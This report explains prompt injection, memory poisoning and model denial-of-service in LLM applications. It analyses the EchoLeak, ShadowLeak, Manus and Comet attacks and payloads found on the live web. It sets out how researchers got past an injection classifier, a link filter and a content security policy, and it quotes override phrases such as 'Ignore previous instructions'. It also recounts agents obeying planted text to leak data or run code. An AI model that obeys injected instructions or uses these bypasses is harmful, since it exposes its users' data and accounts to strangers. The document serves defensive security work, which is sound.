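# Prompt injection, memory corruption and model denial-of-service in applications built on language models

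## How applications built on language models work, and the three threats

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. A language-model application is software that sends text to the model and uses the reply to answer a user or take an action. Chatbots are the best-known kind, but companies also run assistants that read mail, write code or screen job applicants. These applications take their instructions in ordinary language, which exposes them to attack by anyone who can add text to the model's input.

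Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. Memory poisoning plants false facts or instructions in the notes an application keeps between sessions. Model denial-of-service is input that makes the application slow, unusable or too expensive to run. All three attacks exploit how an application assembles the text it sends to the model.

### One request through a mail assistant

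Palo Alto Networks, a security company, divides a typical business application built on a language model into users, the model, the application's own code, data stores and tools. A tool is a function, such as reading mail or executing code, that the model can call through the application. Suppose a company has connected a mail assistant to its staff's mailboxes. On Monday morning Dana, who works in purchasing, asks it whether any supplier has moved a delivery date.

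The application's code first combines her question with other text to form a prompt, which is all the text that the model receives for one reply. The prompt starts with the developer's instructions, or "system prompt". A programmer wrote them months ago, and they set out what the assistant is for, which tools it has and when it must ask before sending anything. The application then adds its memory of Dana, a handful of notes from earlier sessions (she likes short answers, she deals with the Rotterdam warehouse), followed by her question.

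The prompt contains no mail yet, and the model cannot open a mailbox because it can only produce text. Its first reply is a tool call, a line in an agreed format that names the search function and the words to search for. The application's code recognises the format, runs the search with Dana's access rights, adds the messages it finds to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The model may call for another search, or for a draft to a supplier, before it writes Dana a summary. An application that calls tools over several steps to carry out a task is called an agent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle in six steps. The agent receives its prompts, retrieves documents if it has a database, may reason about a plan, generates a tool call, runs the tool, and adds the result to the prompt before returning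 to the retrieval step.

What the model receives at each turn is a single sequence. A small program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. From the sequence so far the model computes

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ),

the probability of each possible next token given the n tokens before it. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The developer's rule about asking before sending might occupy tokens 300 to 340, Dana's question tokens 900 to 920, and a message from a stranger everything from 921 to 1,500. In the formula they are all just x's.

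Developers put markers between the parts, and the companies that make models train them to give the developer's text more weight than the rest, but this learned tendency can fail. Wang and colleagues contrast agents with ordinary programs, which take different kinds of input through separate channels. In an agent, developer, user and tool text share one context with only textual separators between them, so a passage in an email can imitate a trusted instruction. Wang and colleagues also say that hostile text can draw the model's attention away from the system prompt. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one.

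Wang and colleagues treat what the developer and the user write as trusted, and whatever a tool returns as untrusted. Retrieval databases and training data fall in between, since most researchers consider them safe and some do not. For a mail assistant, it is simpler to define untrusted content by its author, as any text in the prompt written by someone whom neither the developer nor the user has authorised to give instructions. A mailbox is full of such text, because anyone who knows Dana's address can write to her.

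### What an attacker can do to the assistant

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it violates: confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (nobody improperly alters data or behaviour) and availability (the service works when people need it). *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) groups attacks on commercial products by these properties and includes examples of prompt injection for all three.

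Say a stranger sends Dana a message that looks like a price list. A paragraph near the bottom tells the assistant to find last month's contracts and forward them to an outside address. Dana never opens the message. On Monday she asks her question about deliveries, the search returns the price list, and the model follows the paragraph as if Dana had written it. This is indirect prompt injection, because the text arrived in content that the application reads. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the application himself. This gains him little if he already has access to everything the assistant can reach, though it may show him the developer's instructions. Some authors count "jailbreaking", persuading a model to ignore its safety rules, as a further form of prompt injection. Wang and colleagues left it out of their survey, and it is a different problem because it doesn't need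 text from a third party.

Forwarding the contracts breached secrecy, and security engineers call sending private data to an attacker exfiltration. Integrity had already been lost when the assistant searched for the contracts, because it was following a stranger's instructions. Rehberger reports a similar real case. In February 2024, a researcher found that text in a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the victim's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. EchoLeak, an attack on the same product that Indusface's *OWASP Top 10 LLM* dates to June 2025, required no click.

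Researchers have focused mostly on the hijacking itself. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 cover attacks on integrity, four on secrecy and two on availability. These counts reflect academic interest and are little evidence of how much damage each kind of attack does. Wang and colleagues searched for "prompt injection attacks" and "LLM agent attacks", which would miss much of the work on exhausting a model, and an attack that hijacks an agent to steal data could reasonably count under either integrity or secrecy.

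Suppose the stranger's paragraph instead tells the assistant to remember that a certain supplier has a new bank account, and the application saves the note. Three weeks later, Dana asks for help with a payment. The application includes the false account number in the prompt alongside her preference for short answers, and nothing marks which note was planted. She may have deleted the original email by then. In this attack, called memory poisoning, prompt injection is often the way in, as it is here, but the harm comes in a later session, which need not contain a hostile message. The false account number compromises integrity, but a planted note could also tell the assistant to leak what Dana writes or to refuse her requests.

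Model denial-of-service harms availability and often costs the operator money. The stranger's mail might tell the assistant to open every attachment in a thread of hundreds and follow each link inside. Each result lengthens the prompt, and longer prompts cost more to process. In the standard design, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The reply is expensive too, because the model generates it one token at a time. *LLM04*, an entry in a list of risks from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), includes a very similar scenario in which text on a web page makes a research tool request page after page.

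An attacker can deny service without hostile instructions, by submitting one long input after another or, as Palo Alto Networks notes, by requesting an enormous amount of repetition in a very short one. Some variants are easy to stop. Rehberger tried to trap ChatGPT in a loop using a tool whose output called for the same tool again, but the application stopped the loop after ten calls, which required only a counter in ordinary code. No comparable counter exists for the forwarded contracts, because a single call does the damage.

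### The older flaws behind the comparisons

Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) remarked that many exploits work by getting a user's data treated as instructions. SQL injection is the classic example. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program might look up a customer by inserting the name a visitor types directly into an SQL query. If the visitor types characters that end the name and begin a new command, the database runs that command. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a query with a placeholder for the name, and the database works out the query's structure before it receives the name. The name then can't become a command, whatever it contains.

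Prompt injection has no such remedy so far. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. Filtering also works less well than it does for web applications. A web filter can look for particular characters and known dangerous patterns, but an instruction to a model can be paraphrased endlessly, in any language and in many encodings, according to course notes from Loyola Marymount University. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has since argued that the comparison with SQL injection is misleading, because a model does not firmly separate data from instructions.

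Stored cross-site scripting is the older attack most similar to memory poisoning. An attacker posts a comment containing program code on a website, and the site saves it. When another visitor opens the page, her browser treats the code as part of the site and runs it with whatever access she has as a logged-in user. As with Dana's false bank account, the attack can take effect long after the attacker has left. Sites prevent this by encoding what they display, so that the browser shows the code as text instead of running it.

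A buffer overflow happens at a lower level of the machine. Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a name, then copies in 200 bytes without checking the length. The extra 136 bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to it. If that includes the address from which the processor takes its next instruction, an attacker who chose the bytes carefully can run their own code.

In network flooding, the attacker sends more traffic than a server or its connection can carry, commonly from thousands of hijacked machines, so legitimate users cannot get through. Model denial-of-service can work with far less traffic. StackHawk's *Understanding and Protecting Against LLM10* gives the example of a script that sends 500 very long requests, too few to count as a network flood.

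The last of the older ideas is the confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to the computer centre's billing file, where it records the cost of each job. A user cannot write to that file, but he can choose where the compiler saves its output. If he names the billing file, the compiler overwrites the bills, because it has permission to write there and no way to check on whose behalf it is writing. Gunasekaran (2023), in *Critical Vulnerabilities for LLM based Applications*, applied the term to language models. It fits the mail assistant because the stranger, who cannot read Dana's mail, uses his text to exploit the assistant's access to it. The comparison also shifts attention from the wording of the attack to how much access the assistant should have had.

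### Two meanings of "memory corruption"

Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, lists "memory corruption" among the risks specific to agents. It uses the term for memory poisoning, in which attackers inject malicious instructions that persistently alter an agent's behaviour. To most programmers, the phrase has for decades meant a class of fault that includes the buffer overflow, in which a program writes outside the computer memory it should use. "Memory-safety bug" is the clearer name for that fault. The two problems have almost nothing in common technically. Dana's false bank account, for example, is a well-formed note stored where notes belong, and storing it involves no write outside the memory the program should use.

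Memory-safety bugs persist, though, and AI systems run on much software that is prone to them. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Trend Micro, identifies 6,086 flaws from 2018 to 2025 that affect AI systems, out of 330,239 entries searched in the public catalogue of known software flaws. Of these 6,086, 3,127 (51.4%) concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, including their drivers and libraries. The report describes this group as primarily memory corruption, of a kind that lets an attacker gain extra privileges or break out of the container that isolates one program from the rest of the machine.

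The figure of 3,127 covers every type of flaw in the layer underneath the model, not just memory-safety bugs. The team sorted the entries with a keyword filter and then a language model, and one flaw can fall into several groups, so the group totals add up to 8,204. The team had a recorded type of weakness for only 664 of the 6,086 entries. Cross-site scripting is the most common type among those, with 62. Integer overflow, in tenth place with 19, is the only one of the ten most common types closely connected to memory safety. The figures support the more modest claim that the layer underneath the model accounts for a large share of known flaws and that traditional memory bugs are common there.

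### How the threats got their names

Preamble, an AI security company, reported the weakness now called prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The company called it command injection and did not disclose it publicly until September. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022) gives the same order of events and names Jon Cefalu as the person who made the report. Others had described the weakness publicly before Preamble did. On 11 September, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained an instruction to write a taunt instead. He then tried prompts that warned the model about such instructions. On 12 September, Willison (2022) named the weakness in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

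These early demonstrations were direct, meaning that the user was the attacker. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the indirect form, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the application will fetch. Rehberger credits them with describing what can go wrong when developers let untrusted data into prompts. Their result was more worrying because the user could also be a victim.

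OWASP published its first list of the ten main risks to language-model applications in the same year; OWASP (2023) is version 1.1, dated 16 October. Prompt injection was first on the list and "Model Denial of Service" fourth. In the 2025 edition, "Model Denial of Service" became *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*. The older entry already mentioned high costs, and the newer one adds the term "denial of wallet" for running them up deliberately. It also covers copying a model through systematic queries, which previously had its own entry. The category is therefore rather mixed, because someone secretly copying a model wants the service to remain available.

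A newer edition, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August, keeps prompt injection at the top. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, published by Infosecurity Magazine, reports that Unbounded Consumption moved from tenth place to sixth. For the first time, OWASP checked its experts' vote against a record of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, it gathered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Prompt injection would not have made the list on those counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. The record could also mean that attackers have easier methods, or that people file an injection under its result, such as a data leak. The top ranking therefore remains a judgment by practitioners. According to Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, whom OWASP (2026) quotes,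 the vote and the record agree best on "excessive agency", the granting of more tools, permissions or independence than a task needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third.

Memory poisoning has no entry of its own among those ten. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* places the technology behind AI memory under "vector and embedding weaknesses", along with document retrieval. OWASP has a separate list for agents, which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* dates to December 2025. According to Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents*, that list includes memory poisoning as entry ASI06.

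So does ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE. Its *Memory* entry (AML.T0080.000) lists direct and indirect prompt injection as ways to plant a false memory. The definition loosely refers to persisting changes to the language model, but only the stored text changes. The entry sits under a broader one, *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which also covers hostile text that persists within a single conversation. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) reported that companies were using web links to write themselves into assistants' memories, and tagged the technique with both the broader entry and the one for prompt injection.

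## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial assistant much like Dana's. It works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and answers questions by searching the mail, files, internal websites and chats that the person asking is allowed to open. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the startup Aim Security, found that a stranger could obtain some of that material by emailing an employee. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack, which the group named EchoLeak. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

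The attacker has no account in the victim's organisation and cannot type into Copilot, which only employees can open. He can only send an email, from any address. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from published material without running it. They also assume that the message gets past the spam filter, which is plausible for plain text with no malware attached, and that the victim uses Copilot now and then.

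Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim does still have to ask Copilot a question. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim Security, gave a slightly different impression in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, where he told Goldman (2025) that Copilot scans mail in the background. In Ravia's more detailed account, the email enters the prompt only when Copilot retrieves it to answer a question.

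### Getting the email into the prompt

Microsoft's outermost control limited who could query Copilot and what Copilot could open for them. This protects the data if the user is the only person giving Copilot instructions, but once Copilot searched an inbox alongside the company's internal files, the sender of an email could give it instructions too.

The attacker cannot know what the victim will ask, so he needs an email that Copilot will retrieve for many different questions. Retrieval systems commonly convert each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and do the same with the question. They then pick the passages whose vectors lie closest to the question's. A usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

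cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way. A short email has one vector and matches few questions. The system cuts a long email into chunks, each with its own vector, so a long email can match more of them.

Ravia's team first considered spreading the chunks out by altering characters in copies of the same text. Using one of OpenAI's conversion models, they found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". They did not know which conversion model Copilot used, or even whether it retrieved text this way. In the end they wrote a long email with sections on common office subjects such as leave and onboarding. Copilot retrieved it for questions on various topics, though Ravia doesn't say how often.

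The email then had to pass a classifier, a program Microsoft had trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them away from the model. It relied on hostile text looking like text addressed to an AI. The team wrote the email as requests to its human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI, and the classifier let it through. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic training examples. More examples would presumably help, but the same request to compile some project files is harmless when a person reads it and dangerous when an assistant with access to those files does.

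### Getting the data out

Once the email was in the prompt, Copilot treated the email's instructions as part of the task. They told the model to put the most sensitive item it could see into a web address on the attacker's server. A server normally logs every address that a browser requests, including any data in the address. The attacker therefore receives the secret when the victim's browser opens the link, even if the page is blank.

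Microsoft had anticipated this, and a filter deleted links to outside sites from Copilot's replies before the user could click them. The replies are in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat window converts into formatted text, and Markdown has several ways of writing a link. The filter recognised the usual one but missed a rarer one that the chat window still turned into a working link. An attacker using only this gap still needed the victim to click, as in the phishing email of February 2024 that Rehberger described.

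Using an image instead of a link removed the need for a click, because a browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page. Markdown's syntax for images is almost the same as for links, so the filter also missed images written in the same rare form. But Copilot also had a content security policy, a list that a website sends to the browser of the hosts from which it may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the browser refused to contact it.

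Ravia reproduces the list of nearly 30 host names and patterns, most of which belong to Microsoft services. The list was safe only if the listed hosts did not pass requests on to other hosts, but some of these services fetch other web pages on request. The team first found such a function in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret. Security engineers call this kind of flaw server-side request forgery.

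Copilot also cites the documents it used for an answer, which might have led the victim back to the email. But the email asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, giving compliance as the reason, and Copilot left it out of the citations. Reddy and Gujral say that the victim would have noticed at most what looked like a broken image. Citing sources is a weak safeguard against injection because the same model follows the attacker's text and compiles the citations.

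### What "LLM scope violation" means

Ravia classes EchoLeak as indirect prompt injection but proposes a narrower term for its central step, "LLM scope violation". In this step, instructions from an untrusted input make the model use trusted data in its prompt without the user's explicit consent. He defends the term by analogy with buffer overflows. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows on the stack, a region of memory, he argues, they could develop a specific protection against them, a marker value that reveals an overflow if it has been overwritten.

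Copilot stayed within the victim's permissions throughout, so Goldman's description of the same class of flaw as tricking a model into reaching data beyond what it is authorised to handle is looser and slightly misleading here. Ravia compares the flaw to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges even when a less privileged user starts it, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

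Consent makes Ravia's definition difficult to apply. Suppose a supplier emails Dana to ask how many pallets her company will need next month, and she tells her assistant to draft a reply. The assistant has to look up the answer to an outsider's question in internal files, which is the same movement of data as in EchoLeak. A rule that kept outside text away from internal data would block both the theft and Dana's draft. To tell them apart, the application would need to know what Dana had asked for and which data her request covered.

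Ravia says the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, documents fetched for the current question, and details such as the names of the user and her organisation. The attacker could not browse the company's files at will, but he didn't have to know what secrets existed or what the files were called, because the model could pick out the most sensitive item. Only a language model makes this selection possible, and the same is true of the underlying fault, which is that the model obeys a retrieved email using the reader's access.

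The incomplete link filter and the overly broad list of allowed hosts are ordinary web flaws, of a kind also found on sites with no AI. EchoLeak needed both these flaws and prompt injection. Without the injection, an outsider could not have placed an image in Copilot's reply. If the web controls had worked, the injected text could still have distorted an answer, but it could not have sent data out through an image.

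Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Ravia calls it the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause concrete damage. Willison (2025) calls it "an extended variant" of leaks already seen in a dozen products, and an example of the "lethal trifecta", his term for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. The two descriptions are compatible, since the ingredients were familiar but getting past several controls without a click was an achievement. Reddy and Gujral go further and say that EchoLeak turned prompt injection from a theoretical risk into a demonstrated one, noting that earlier attacks had produced no confirmed real-world breach. But EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers against a real product, and it had not produced such a breach either.

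### Disclosure and severity

Gruss told Goldman that his team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. They found the flaw in January and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but discovered further related problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May as well. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Gruss's company disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Gruss said five months was very long for such a fix, and attributed part of the delay to Microsoft needing time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

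Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". A month later, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the American standards institute NIST, gave it 7.5, or "high". According to the record in the database GCVE (2025), both found that the attack works over a network, is not complex, requires no privileges or user interaction, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. The two scores differ because only Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component (a "changed" scope) and that there was a small loss of integrity. Under the published scoring formula, the change of scope alone would raise 7.5 to 8.6, and the loss of integrity accounts for the rest. Microsoft's view of integrity seems better, since the email altered Copilot's answer and removed a source from it.

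CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft first classified the flaw as command injection. The GCVE record now uses the broader class of injection, which it defines as a failure to neutralise "special elements" in text passed to another component. That definition fits the link that got past the filter, but it fits the email less well because ordinary English requests contain no special elements to neutralise.

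A Microsoft spokesperson told Goldman that the company had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers. Aim Labs knew of no victims either, and three days after disclosure the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the flaw's exploitation status as "none". Any stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, so the company was in the best position to know, but the spokesperson did not explain in the statement how it had checked.

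### ShadowLeak: the same theft from the provider's servers

A week after EchoLeak became public, the security company Radware reported a similar flaw to OpenAI. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads sources for five to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail as well as the web. In Radware's demonstration, the attacker sends the user an email with instructions that may be invisible to a human reader. When the user later asks for a report on the day's mail, the agent reads a genuine message containing an employee's name and address, and then the attacker's email. Following the attacker's instructions, it opens a page on the attacker's server with those details in the URL.

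Deep Research was harder to mislead than this outline suggests. It refused when the team asked for the data directly and when they presented the request as the user's own. They made progress after learning which tool the agent used to open pages, helped by the parts of its reasoning that the model displayed. Even then, the agent often failed to open the address, or opened it without the personal details. The version that worked presented the transfer as an authorised office procedure and had the model encode the details before sending them. According to Radware, the encoded details then passed the checks on outgoing requests because they looked like a harmless string of characters. Radware claims a success rate of 100% "in repeated tests" but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

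In EchoLeak the victim's browser requested the image, while in ShadowLeak the request came from OpenAI's servers. In ShadowLeak, nothing needed to appear on the user's screen, and the stolen data left without passing through her device or her employer's network, where a security team might have caught it. Radware also found no limit on the addresses the agent could open, whereas applications often restrict the hosts from which a chat window can load images.

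Radware slightly overstates the contrast between EchoLeak and ShadowLeak. In EchoLeak, the browser contacted a Microsoft host, and Microsoft's server made the final request to the attacker. A company could have spotted the theft by decrypting its staff's traffic and reading full URLs, but checking only host names would have shown an employee using Teams. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025 without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

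### Which fixes would have broken the chain

Reddy and Gujral set out eight defences in a grid and mark which steps of EchoLeak each would stop. The grid is theoretical, because they state that they ran no experiments, although a sentence introducing it refers to "our tests". Some of its entries also look doubtful when checked against the steps of the attack.

Retrieval is the earliest place to intervene. Reddy and Gujral propose that Copilot answer from internal sources by default and use outside mail only when the user asks for it. They say in their discussion that EchoLeak then "fails by design", which is right for a question about an internal project, although they mark the measure as failing against zero-click theft in their grid. For questions like Dana's about late deliveries, the answers are in outside mail, so the user has to ask for it, and the hostile message can come in with it.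 A finer version would track where each piece of data came from and restrict what the application may do with it.

They also suggest labelling outside text and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside the labels. This might well have stopped the email that Aim Labs wrote, but it offers no guarantee, because it relies on the model's learned tendency to follow the developer's text over other text.

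Controls on the reply are more reliable because ordinary code can enforce them. Removing every outside link and image would have prevented the leak, provided Copilot interpreted the Markdown exactly as the chat window did. The grid rates this kind of output check as ineffective against images that load automatically, yet Reddy and Gujral's description of the check includes dropping images the application does not allow. Asking the user to approve each outside request would also have interrupted the theft if the user understood what she was approving.

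A list of approved hosts, marked as a success in the grid, would have achieved little by itself, because Copilot already had one and the attack went through a host on it, a Teams service. Microsoft would have had to remove that service from the list or stop it from fetching arbitrary addresses. One way to restrict such a service is to make it fetch only addresses that carry a valid signature from the application, which an attacker cannot forge.

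Closing one relay leaves others open, and a later attack on Copilot used one of them. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that began when the victim clicked a crafted link to a Microsoft site, which passed the attacker's instructions to Copilot's search. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, a timing fault let an image load while the reply was still arriving, and Microsoft's search engine Bing relayed the request past the content security policy. A year earlier, Ravia had published a list of approved hosts that included Bing. Microsoft has since fixed this vulnerability too.

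The controls on images would not have affected ShadowLeak, because the agent opened the attacker's page with its own browsing tool. Radware recommends stripping hidden text from email, which it considers only partly effective, and monitoring whether the agent's actions match the user's goal. Radware sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in the second recommendation. A cruder remedy, based on Willison's trifecta, is to remove one of the three ingredients. Copilot would have lost little, because an office assistant can answer most questions without loading images from outside. But Deep Research exists to open unfamiliar web pages, and a report that draws on both a user's mail and the web requires all three ingredients.

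## Manus and hostile web pages: injected text that triggers actions

EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were ways to steal data, but injected text can do harm in more ways when an agent can run programs, make payments or delete files. Manus is such an agent, and Butterfly Effect, a Chinese startup headquartered in Singapore, developed it to carry out tasks with little supervision. Users can connect it to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes how the security research group Salt Labs tested that connection in 2026.

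### An email that ran code in Manus

Salt Labs first sent an email containing a hidden instruction. Manus identified it as malicious and told the user so. The researchers concluded, however, that Manus had already been trying to follow the instruction, and that a security mechanism had interrupted it only because the action looked dangerous.

The team then looked for a version the mechanism would not recognise. After several failures, they disguised a short program so that it no longer looked like code. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to display it, and ran the program on the server in the process. The program was a single harmless, basic statement, and it produced the output the team expected. Manus warned the user about the email only after the program had run.

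A control has to act after the agent decides to use a tool and before the tool takes effect. The safeguard in the first test did this. In the second test, the warning could at best have prompted the user to disconnect the mailbox or change a password, which would limit further damage but not recover a file already sent out. A program can send a file in under a second, while the user of an unattended agent may not read the warning for hours.

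The test showed that text in a stranger's email could run as code, but because that code was a harmless statement, the test did not show what hostile code could have reached. That depends on which files and login credentials the server held and whether programs there could contact outside addresses. An earlier demonstration suggests the exposure could be serious. In Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, injected text made Manus open its internal code editor to the internet and send the attacker the address and password. The tool that opened the connection did not require human approval, which would have been a control in the sense above.

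Salt Labs reported the problem through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it "has since been resolved". It is unclear from the statement TechRadar quotes whether Manus now detects that disguise or no longer runs code taken from email. Detecting only that disguise would leave Manus open to others. Salt Labs concludes that inspecting prompts and model behaviour is necessary but not enough, and that security must also cover what the agent does with its tools.

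### How access limits the damage

An injection can do only as much damage as the agent's tools and accounts allow. IANS's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026) states that a compromised assistant effectively compromises everything it has access to. Dana's assistant could forward the contracts because it could send mail. If it had been able only to read mail, and its chat window had loaded no external content, the injected paragraph could have distorted her summary but not sent the contracts anywhere. Developers can limit the damage by withholding tools or by having ordinary code check each tool call, as the CaMeL design does.

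Injected text can do a lot of harm through a browser agent because the agent can use the sites where its user is logged in. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an attack on Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. One hostile page contained a fake user request granting the agent permission to share personal information with a particular site. Instructions on a second page relied on this false permission. The agent went to Gmail, collected the contents of the emails and submitted them to an address the testers controlled. Perplexity's security lead says the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

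If an agent has access to a database, injected text can make it damage records as well as leak them. Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a demonstration in which an attack through an agent encrypted every email address in a customer table with the attacker's key. As with ransomware, the company would need the key or a backup to recover the addresses. Trend Micro points out that without an agent, the hostile text would have sat in a database row and done nothing. An agent can also let attackers reach old, known bugs in internal systems that nobody had bothered to exploit.

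An agent's list of permissions may not show everything it can reach, because access to one account often gives access to others. Many sites let users log in through an emailed link, so an agent that can read a mailbox may also be able to enter the owner's accounts on those sites. In August 2026, researchers at Zenity showed how an attacker who controlled a browser agent could exploit this. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the attacker could read a login message in the victim's Gmail and use it to enter her account on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That account might in turn be connected to Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

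TechRadar quotes a consumer survey by the company Menlo, which found that 36% had given agents access to email and 20% to financial accounts. The difference suggests that people are more cautious with money than with email. This caution is sensible, but it offers less protection if a bank or payment service accepts an email as proof of identity.

### Ten payloads on live websites

Researchers chose the targets in all these demonstrations. Security companies have searched the public web for payloads, the passages of hostile text, to learn what other people are attempting. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten that Forcepoint, one of these companies, had found by April 2026. Forcepoint's monitoring flagged pages containing phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions" or "If you are an LLM", and Sewani analysed what the surrounding text was meant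 to do.

| What the text asks for | Where it sits on the page | What an agent would need to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Send a secret key that gives access to an online service | Comment in the page's code | Access to such a key and a way to send it |
| Open an administration page | Comment in the page's code | A browser, preferably logged in |
| Delete a directory, possibly of backups | Visible text | A command line with administrator rights |
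| Pay $5,000 through PayPal | Comment in the page's code | A payment account |
| Donate through a link to the payment service Stripe | Metadata | A payment account |
| Refuse questions about the page on copyright grounds | Hidden block | Nothing beyond answering |
| Reply with a generic refusal | Comment in the page's code | Nothing beyond answering |
| Send users to the website | Near-invisible text | Nothing beyond answering |
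| Credit the site's author and suggest hiring him | Hidden footer | Nothing beyond answering |
| Produce an answer of the site's choosing, perhaps as a test | Hidden paragraph | Nothing beyond answering |

Five of the ten would work on a simple chatbot that reads the page, but the worst result would be a useless or misleading answer. The other five need an agent with particular access. Sewani likewise says that impact scales with privilege, and calls a browser assistant that can only summarise "low-risk".

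Sewani is less convincing when he concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes". The ten pages show only that somebody published the text, and he names no agent that obeyed it and no victim. He infers that the PayPal payload was ready for use rather than a probe because it gives an exact sum and step-by-step directions, but a prankster could have written it just as precisely. Several of the others read like jokes. The text that invokes copyright also includes a request for a poem about corn, and the author who wants credit for his page asks for the word "cows" throughout the summary. The payload meant to produce a refusal is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani takes to be camouflage. The payload that attempts to steal a key mentions a "flag", the usual word for the hidden prize in a hacking contest, so it may be left over from one.

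Searching for stock phrases also tends to find crude attacks. It would have missed EchoLeak's email, which never mentioned AI. The search returns many harmless pages too, because articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Sewani says that telling attacks from harmless pages requires context, such as whether the page hides the text and whether the text gives an order or cites an example.

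Google had the same difficulty in a much larger search of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, where many matches came from research papers and security articles. According to SecurityWeek, Google used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove these. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that the archive covers two to three billion pages a month and that Google left out social media.

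The remainder included harmless pranks, attempts to influence search results, attempts to keep AI agents away and some malicious instructions. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many pages that was. Google also found commands to delete a user's files, which it thought unlikely to succeed. Google says, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, that it mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be running experiments or pranks, without the advanced techniques in recent research.

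Help Net Security reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did see the same wording on several sites. Sewani takes this as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a joke from one another would also produce matching text.

### Payment scams and tools for sale

Stronger evidence of criminal intent came in July 2026, when the security company Zscaler described two campaigns aimed at AI agents. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and filled its pages with search terms so that coding agents would find it. SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* explains that human visitors saw a demand to buy a "developer key". Text positioned off the screen contained instructions for agents to pay the fee of 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency amount worth a few dollars. Amit Banker of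 Zscaler suspects that the attackers kept the fee low to stay within the spending limits that users set for agents.

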